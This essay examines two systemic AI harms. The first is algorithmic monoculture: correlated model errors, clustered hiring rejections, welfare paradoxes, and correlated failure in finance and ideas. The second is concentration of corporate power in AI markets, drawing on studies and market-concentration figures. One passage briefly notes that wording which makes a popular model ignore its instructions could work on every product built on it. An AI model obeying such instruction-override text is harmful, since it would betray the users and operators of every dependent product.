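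The harm would be most serious where a single recording is important evidence and people have few other ways to find out the truth. A witness who films soldiers mistreating a prisoner may have the only evidence of what happened. If officials can dismiss the film as AI-generated, and no independent newspaper is left to look for other witnesses, the prisoner has little chance of proving the mistreatment in court.

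## Algorithmic monoculture: many decisions resting on the same few models

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite monoculture as a reason to oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They predict that such policies would reduce competition among companies selling AI models, so more applications would depend on the same model. Anyone who found a weakness in that model could exploit it in every application that used it, much as worms in the 2000s exploited weaknesses in Windows.

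The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same variety. When decision-makers share a model, or use models that make similar mistakes, the same people can succeed or fail everywhere, which is called outcome homogenization. Monoculture doesn't always have this effect. If employers shared a model that chose applicants partly by lottery, with a new draw for each employer, few applicants would be rejected everywhere.

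Monoculture is different from bias. A model that unfairly rejects women does harm even if only one employer uses it, while a widely shared model may shut out people who have only an unusual CV in common. Monoculture is also different from market concentration. One vendor could build a different model for each client, and ten rival companies that train their models on similar data could sell products that make the same mistakes, so breaking up a dominant AI company might not end monoculture.

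### Measuring who fails everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of outcome homogenization. They divide the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the decisions were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than chance predicts.

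Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject about 8 of the applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%), but if they share a model, all three will reject the same 200.

| | Independent errors | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections by each employer | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants whom no employer rejects | 512 | 800 |
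| Applicants whom one or two employers reject | 480 | 0 |
| Applicants whom all three reject | 8 | 200 |
| Ratio of observed to expected | 1 | 25 |

An auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find no difference between the two cases, because average accuracy is the same. The employers make 600 mistakes in total either way, but with a shared model all 600 affect the same 200 people, and having no job offers is much worse than having one offer instead of two.

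A higher ratio doesn't always mean more harm, because the highest possible ratio rises as the model gets more accurate. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 10% of qualified applicants, the ratio would rise to 100, but the number of people shut out would fall to 100. The ratio measures how strongly failures cluster, so judging the harm also requires knowing how many people are wrongly rejected everywhere and what they lose.

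Bommasani and Creel's team also tested whether shared components cause this clustering. Models trained for different tasks on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples of the same population, though average accuracy was almost identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

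Their results for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses, were mixed. In tests on photographs, classifiers built on a shared foundation model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that the foundation model's much larger training set kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of the test photographs. Sharing a component therefore doesn't always make errors more alike.

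### Rival products that make the same mistakes

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for clustering in products that companies were already selling. They used an audit of commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, with three competing systems for each of three tasks. On all eleven sets of test data, all three systems failed on the same items more often than chance predicts. Three of the eleven sets give the following ratios:

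| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected to defeat all three | Actually defeated all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Recognising speech (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Judging whether a text is positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

Upgrades did little for the people whom every product failed. When one company's system improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on items that both rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system fixed its errors on 78 texts in the WAIMAI data that its rivals also got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that they got wrong, so there was no net gain on such texts.

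Some of this clustering probably occurs because some items are hard for everyone, not because the systems share technology. Human labellers tended to disagree more about the faces that all three systems misread. But all three also misread some faces that almost every person labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues could not test how much shared training data or components contributed, because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

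Language models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

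When models are wrong, they can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models may also agree more partly because the questions they still get wrong are the trickiest or have faulty answer keys. The models are also now about two years old or older. But if the trend has continued, buying the best available model from a different company gives less protection against shared errors than buyers might expect.

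Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate real CVs for real job descriptions, and simulated firms using the ratings to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. If 20 firms each picked a quarter at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% would get none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because the firms would all interview the same quarter. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably a poor fit, so these figures are not rates of wrongful exclusion.

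### Evidence from four million job applications

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like at least 50 of the client's current employees in the same role. Employers were unlikely to look further at applicants the model did not recommend.

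Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If rejections had been independent at that rate for every position, only about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten. The researchers' own comparison allowed for some positions being stricter than others, and the share of people rejected everywhere was still higher than expected for every number of applications.

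Different models had assessed most of these people, but the models came from one vendor, pymetrics, and used the same game results, which it kept for 330 days. Someone who played badly therefore carried those results into every application to a pymetrics employer during that time.

The researchers had pymetrics run the applications of 939 people through 495 models, and even the least successful person got 52 recommendations. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. When the simulation limited people to positions that similar applicants had applied for, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

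Bommasani, Bana and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment clustered no more than chance predicts, so the team suggests that the excess clustering in its own results may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The earlier researchers designed their fictitious applications to be about equally appealing, apart from characteristics such as race and age, so employers had few real differences to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, so even competent recruiters working independently would reject some of the same people. The pymetrics study also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so we don't know how many rejections were mistakes. Most people in the data applied for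 only one position. The study is good evidence that rejections cluster under a single vendor, but much weaker evidence of how many people lost a job as a result.

The same records show how a shared system can spread racial bias, which is closer to the harm on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. American regulators look for evidence of discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of about 90%, which passes this test. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data failed it for Black applicants, and the failing positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people in the data.

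An audit that averages results across a vendor's clients can therefore hide discrimination. Discrimination occurred even though the games contained no obvious information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. But nearly nine tenths of the positions passed, and the bias varied between positions, so the same prejudice was not copied to every employer.

### How a better algorithm can make every firm worse off

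Monoculture can also harm the firms that adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that competing firms can each have good reason to use a more accurate shared algorithm, yet hire worse candidates as a result.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list.

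Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Rankings become less likely the more pairs of candidates they have in the wrong order. (This is the Mallows model, one of the models of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use.) A firm whose rival already uses the algorithm can reason as follows:

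1. If it hires first, the algorithm's top choice is worth 147 on average, compared with 143 for its own top choice. The algorithm gains it about 4.
2. If it hires second and uses the algorithm, it gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 100 on average. With its own ranking it would get 103, because whenever it disagreed with its rival about who was best, its own favourite would still be available. The algorithm costs it about 3.
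3. It is equally likely to hire first or second, so on balance it does better with the algorithm.

If the rival uses its own ranking, the case for the algorithm is stronger still, because the two firms' errors are then independent. The average value of the person a firm hires is:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 124.2 | 122.9 |
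| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 123.6, when they would have had 124.2 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms lose because two independent assessments contain more information than one shared assessment, even a slightly better one. The loss occurs even though the algorithm works as intended and no unusual event has exposed a hidden flaw.

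Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the earlier firm ranks candidates less accurately. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, that produces the paradox.

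The loss in the example is less than half a percent, and a much more accurate algorithm would make both firms better off. The danger is greatest when a shared tool is only slightly better than the varied judgements it replaces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare lost in hiring markets where firms may follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

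### When the number of jobs is fixed

The three-employer example assumes that employers can hire everyone they approve of. In practice, most have a fixed number of vacancies, and one person can hold only one full-time job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market with these limits, in which firms see only an imperfect estimate of each applicant's true value. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate instead of each making its own.

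Monoculture doesn't change how many people go without a job, because the number of jobs is the same, but it does lead firms to hire weaker people. With many independent estimates, an applicant gets a job if the highest estimate is high enough. The highest estimate separates strong applicants from weak ones well if extreme errors are rare. Otherwise, it may reflect a lucky error.

Successful applicants, however, gain from monoculture. Someone who impresses one firm impresses them all, so everyone who gets a job gets it at the firm they most wanted to join. Sending out many applications also helps less, which is fairer to people who cannot send many. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when the firms chose independently at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same language model.

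Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use this reasoning to argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. If ten firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. They also argue that a shared system could combine many independent assessments into one score. In their simulations, the combined system hired the best people, separate systems did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. But they doubt that combining assessments is practical, since someone would first have to produce them all separately.

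Their argument convincingly rebuts the claim that monoculture causes unemployment. It is less convincing about harm to individuals, because a strong applicant whom a shared model undervalues is more likely to end up without a job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that good algorithms would respond when people gain skills or experience, so the same people need not be left without jobs every year. The pymetrics records show that real systems can be slower to respond.

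The argument also depends on competition for a limited number of places, which many important decisions don't involve. If every bank's identity check fails to recognise a woman's face, her refusal doesn't free up an account for someone else. The same is true of a missed cancer or a voice assistant that can't understand a stammer, and in such cases the arithmetic of the three employers applies directly. Automated government decisions, such as fraud checks on welfare claims, often work this way too. Exclusion is therefore likely to be more serious where a system decides whether a person qualifies for something than where it ranks people for limited places.

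### People share biases too

Human recruiters learn from the same culture and often make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Critics of algorithms sometimes overlook this and compare algorithms with an imaginary world of independent human judges.

In one direct comparison, people shared mistakes with each other more often than AI models did. Toups and colleagues examined the judgements of two dermatologists and two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. The members of each pair misjudged the same photographs more often than expected by chance, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. A comparison of two people and two models can't establish a general rule, but it shows that replacing people with software need not increase shared errors.

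However, the models' shared errors were spread less evenly across skin tones than the dermatologists' were. The rate at which both models failed was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected by chance for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference between skin tones. A hospital that replaced them with these models might therefore reduce shared failures overall but widen the racial gap in who suffers them.

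Human bias also varies from firm to firm. *Picking on the Same Person* cites research finding that about a fifth of firms accounted for almost half of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant rejected because of that bias may be treated better at the next firm. If all firms used the same biased model, the applicant would face the same bias at every firm, although a regulator would have only one model to inspect and correct.

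*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, asks when such uniform treatment wrongs someone. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a special moral concern when a shared algorithm or shared data spreads the same arbitrary rule and closes off a broad range of opportunities, even if the people excluded don't belong to any recognised group. A single arbitrary decision usually isn't such a concern, because an applicant rejected over the font on a CV can go elsewhere. Uniformity isn't wrong in itself either, since every hospital refuses to employ surgeons without medical training and nobody thinks this unfair.

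In later work, Creel suggests that firms should add some randomness to their screening, so that different people get through at different firms. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting through the first stage is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They also argue that people who are screened out may still have had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the title when the season began. The comparison seems apt for applicants who could have prepared better, but it is less apt for someone rejected over an irrelevant trait they can't change, because the team could have won its matches.

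### When everything fails at once

A shared weakness can also make many organisations fail at the same moment. In the clearest recent case, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No AI model or attacker was involved. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but essential services depended on many of them.

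AI models could fail in a similar way. If an attacker finds wording that makes a popular model ignore its instructions, the same wording may work on every product built on that model. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy is more competition, including the release of open-weight models, which would reduce dependence on any one supplier. But if thousands of companies build on the same open-weight model, they will share its flaws too, and no supplier can correct all the copies at once.

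A second model is a weaker check than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A company that uses one model to supervise another should therefore test how often both make the same mistake.

In finance, shared models could worsen a fall in prices. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues examined this danger in a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system. Banks and funds that use similar models are likely to hold similar assets. When prices fall, the models may recommend the same sales, which push prices down further and prompt more sales. Investors who have borrowed heavily must sell soonest, and automated trading leaves less time to intervene.

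Many firms could also underestimate the same danger before a crisis, because severe crises are rare and their models have little data about them to learn from. If someone then discovered a flaw in a widely used model, firms might abandon it all at once, causing the sudden rush to sell that they feared.

Finance had these problems before modern AI. Automated trading probably contributed to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators then introduced new limits, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a good example of regulators responding to a new danger.

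Cecchetti and colleagues largely share that confidence. They think adjusting existing rules would probably be enough, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital and extending circuit breakers to more markets. But they add that dependence on a few AI providers and similar models may require changes beyond the current rules for banks. They explain how AI could worsen a crisis, but do not show that AI has already caused one or estimate how likely one is.

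Correlated failure could do more damage in a day than unfair screening does in years. It is also easier to notice and trace, which gives companies and governments a stronger reason to prevent the next case. A flaw that has no effect until a crisis may be the exception, because firms can profit from the shared model for years before they discover the flaw.

### Fewer ideas

Monoculture may also reduce the variety of what people write, study and try. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that different language models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. They also cite evidence that a language model writes code that is less varied than the code it learned from, and that changing the model's settings doesn't fix this.

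A writer who asks a chatbot for a plot may still get a better one than they would have thought of, even if thousands of others get nearly the same plot. As with Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms, a tool that improves each person's work can make the collective result worse.

Scientists may face the same conflict. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., *Nature*, 2026) analysed millions of research papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but their work as a group covered a narrower range of topics. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists crowd into those areas. This mechanism doesn't depend on sharing one model, since scientists using different AI tools might all move towards the same data. The findings can't fully separate the effect of AI from the choices of the scientists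 who adopted it.

Hedden and Raghavan mostly defend monoculture, but they think the loss of exploration is perhaps the most compelling objection to it. Suppose doctors can choose between two treatments, and the better one fails its first few patients. If all the doctors rely on one shared record of results, they may all drop that treatment and never learn that it was better. If doctors in different regions keep separate records, some will probably see better early results and keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan proved, for a simple model of such choices, that over a long enough period people miss the better option more often with a shared record than with separate ones.

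In the model, everyone always picks whatever looks best at the time. In reality, some people ignore recommendations, and companies such as Google and Netflix deliberately try out results they expect to be slightly worse, to learn from them. A shared system that experimented well could find good options faster than separate groups, because everyone would learn from every trial.

Competition also encourages variety in some fields. Drug companies have little reason to chase the same compound if only one of them can patent it, and novelists want their books to stand out. People writing school essays or routine reports gain much less from being different, so that kind of writing will probably become uniform first. The harm there may be slight. It would be much greater in science, but very hard to measure, because nobody can count the discoveries scientists would have made by working on a wider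 range of problems.

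## Corporate power: whether a few AI companies can entrench themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor include concentration of power among the eleven systemic harms, but they do not say who would hold the power or over what. Companies can hold at least three kinds of power, and each becomes entrenched in its own way:

- **Market power** is the ability to raise prices or keep rivals out. It is entrenched when customers stay even though someone else offers a better or cheaper product, because switching costs too much or the rival can't get the supplies it needs to grow.
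- **Political power** is influence over laws and officials. It is entrenched when a government depends on a company so heavily that even newly elected leaders who want to restrain it cannot.
- **Gatekeeping** is control over what users see and do. It is entrenched when neither users nor the businesses that want to reach them have a practical way around the company.

A large market share does not by itself entrench a company. In 2008 Nokia sold about 40% of the world's mobile phones, but five years later it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

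### A company in control of every device

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly trust markets to punish companies whose AI causes accidents. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they make an exception for a company so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation for the harm it caused. Their example is a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on a catastrophic scale. They write that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the possible accident.

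They don't defend the comparison at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. The accident might never happen, whereas the company's position would affect people every day. Its agent could decide which shop to buy from and which news to read aloud, and the company could charge businesses to be chosen. Dissatisfied customers would have no alternative, and a regulator that suspended the agent would disable most of the country's phones. Concentration would also make the accident larger. If ten companies had equal shares, a fault in one company's agent would reach a tenth of the devices, unless the rivals' models made the same mistake.

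The comparison is less helpful for accidents worse than data loss. If a failure could bring down civilisation, as Narayanan and Kapoor briefly suggest, concentration would matter mainly because it made that failure possible.

The example is hypothetical, but Apple's and Google's operating systems already run nearly all smartphones. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Apple would base its own AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple still decides what its assistant may do and could later change supplier, so the deal does not give Google control of iPhones.

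### Why limits on access could concentrate the market

Narayanan and Kapoor's other distinctive claim is that nonproliferation would make concentration worse. Their examples of nonproliferation include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models.

Licences can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If testing and legal work cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend all of it. A ban on open-weight models would remove a cheap substitute that limits what other developers can charge. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees would have the deep access that safety research needs.

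The essay cites no study of this effect, but privacy law offers some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for EU visitors. They dropped small vendors more often than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. A licence that a company needed before it could operate might have a more lasting effect.

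People who favour restrictions can accept all of this and still think unrestricted access is more dangerous. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove many safeguards with further training. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it. On this view, a more concentrated market might be worth accepting to reduce that risk.

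Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the tension between the two defences is inescapable. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but it would increase market concentration. Encouraging open-source AI would make society more resilient but would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". For now, they recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and open releases while becoming better prepared to change course.

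Changing course may be harder than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. A government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It could repeal a licensing law, but the companies that benefited from the law would have plenty of money to defend it. Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to licensing and to restrictions on open-weight models, but in their 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

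### How a lead could become permanent

The most common argument for entrenchment starts with the cost of computing. Suppose developing a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs another $20. A company with 100 million customers has to charge each of them $30 to break even, while a rival with 10 million has to charge $120. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that the market for foundation models has features of a natural monopoly.

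*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also describes a feedback loop. Companies with more computing power build better models. These attract customers and developers, whose payments finance the next generation of data centres. The richest companies can also reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance.

The loop is weaker if rivals can catch up cheaply. If the rival in the example could nearly match the leader's model for $50 million, it would need only $25 from each of its 10 million customers and could undercut the leader. Whether computing costs entrench a company therefore depends more on how much rivals must spend to catch up than on how much the company spent to get ahead.

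Control of cloud computing and chips could keep followers out more directly. A company that sells computing power to its rivals can charge them more or serve them last, which economists call foreclosure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also offer their own models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that in 2024 the European Commission identified access to computing, cloud services, data and distribution as potential sources of foreclosure and lock-in, along with the cost of switching suppliers and the difficulty of making their systems work together.

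Partnerships can create similar ties without a merger. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The cloud companies gained shares or rights to revenue, and some say in the developers' decisions. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for start-ups to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two months later, the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

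User data may be a weaker barrier to entry than people once expected. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most training data. A company with a billion users still learns what people want from its product, but an entrant doesn't need comparable data to train a good model.

Distribution is probably a stronger barrier, because many people use whatever is already on their phone. In August 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement on other companies' phones and browsers. Google spent more than $26 billion on such deals in 2021. In September 2025, the judge barred exclusive contracts for both search and the Gemini app, so that Google could not use the same method to dominate AI assistants.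 He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that the largest technology companies, which grew on an open internet and then built closed services on top of it, now want to carry their market power into AI.

Business customers can also become tied to a model by adapting their work to it. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mathematically model a developer deciding how open to make its technology. Openness makes the technology cheaper for customers to adapt but can also help them use a rival's. If customers can still use what they have learned when they switch, the developer finds it harder to keep them. Xu and colleagues also find that a government subsidy can leave customers with higher charges and adaptation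 costs, because the developer changes its price and openness in response.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. If four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here.

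Squaring gives large companies more weight. If the two smallest companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 400 to 3,400. Under US merger guidelines, regulators consider a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. They presume that a merger raising the index by more than 100 in such a market would harm competition, though the companies can try to prove otherwise.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for successive layers of the AI industry, as of July 2026:

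| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
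| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The AI chip market is far more concentrated than the market in which the well-known AI companies compete. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips, and that share alone gives the chip market a concentration index of at least 7,400.

The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated since Akimitsu's data. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* shows the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rising from 61% to 63% over the two years to the third quarter of 2025. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) shows it back at about 61% a year later, in a market worth $168 billion a quarter. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Akimitsu's figure of 1,410 equals the sum of the squares of the three companies' shares in late 2025, and the same calculation gives 1,293 for the latest shares. Anthropic and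 SpaceX have both entered the top ten, but the analyst who compiled the figures expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

The score for AI models is less reassuring than it looks. OpenRouter is a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, so it attracts people who like to shop around. Among consumers, one product is far ahead, though estimates of its lead differ widely:

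- EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers website and app use of six chatbots in September 2026.
- Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.4% of web traffic, with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude catching up.
- Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported a still lower share in June.

ChatGPT alone would contribute 6,561 to the index with a share of 81%, 3,181 with 56.4%, and almost 2,500 with just under 50%. The consumer market is highly concentrated by any of these estimates, though ChatGPT's lead seems to be shrinking. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a growing market splitting among rivals.

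Akimitsu found that frontier AI development is more concentrated by country than by company. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in his 2025 sample, and American organisations released 68. The concentration index, calculated as if each country were a single firm, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, though the latest figure covers only 23 models. No single company seems close to controlling the development of AI models, but the Chinese and American governments have authority over almost all the leading companies.

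### Who benefits from the bottlenecks

Akimitsu acknowledges that a high index does not prove that a company has market power. The company may have won a large share by being better, and a high index is weak evidence of market power if customers can easily switch to products outside the market it covers. Switching is less of a concern for chip equipment, because chipmakers have no ready substitute for ASML's most advanced machines.

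Akimitsu also argues that some of these bottlenecks are dangerous because supply could stop, not because prices could rise. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a tiny fraction of their cost. If it were 0.1%, doubling the price of gallium would make a chip only 0.1% more expensive. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium may be unable to make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

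Chipmakers, equipment suppliers and governments hold more of the power in these layers than OpenAI or Anthropic do. American competition law is hard to apply to most of it because the companies or refineries are abroad. But a shortage can still entrench the AI companies that have already secured their supply. If packaging capacity is full for two years, a company with orders in place will get its chips, while an entrant with equally good ideas will have to wait.

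### Rivals, falling prices and open-weight models

Competition among AI developers is strong in several ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI company all build large models, as do several Chinese companies. Smaller companies can enter the market by renting computers instead of building data centres.

Prices also fall quickly once other developers catch up. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) found in March that an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about five months old, on selected benchmarks. Qwen cost $0.10 per million input tokens (roughly, pieces of words), compared with $3.00 for Claude. These benchmarks may overstate how similar the models are in everyday work, but a developer can't charge a high price for long if a similar model soon becomes available at a thirtieth of the price.

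Publicly available models are the main reason to doubt that the computing loop will entrench anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan think these models are at most a few months behind the best, and many customers don't need the best. In Akimitsu's data, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

Open-weight models are a limited counterweight, however. They need the same scarce chips, and a company that publishes one model can keep the next one private. Xu and colleagues treat openness as a business decision that developers revise when their interests change. A few months' lead could also matter more in future if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, because the leader might use that time to get further ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a sudden change is unlikely.

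Investors' money could entrench the leading AI companies, but relying on it could also make them vulnerable. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Few entrants can raise comparable sums. But Axios also reports that American technology companies have suddenly become keen on open-weight models, which threatens the returns those investors expect.

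Cheap models are a much better check on prices than on gatekeeping, because a free model that someone has to find and install is a weak rival to an assistant that comes with the phone. Cheap models may do even less to limit political power, which depends on a company's wealth and connections.

### Influence over governments

Lobbying spending is the easiest form of political influence to count. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. Meta, which also has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million. Election spending soon became much larger. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation.

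These sums show how much the companies want influence, but not how much they get. The companies also disagree with each other, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory also gives a reason to be cautious about that side, because a large developer could benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that powerful models be licensed. A safety rule can still be good if a company supports it, but the company's support is a reason to check whom the rule would exclude.

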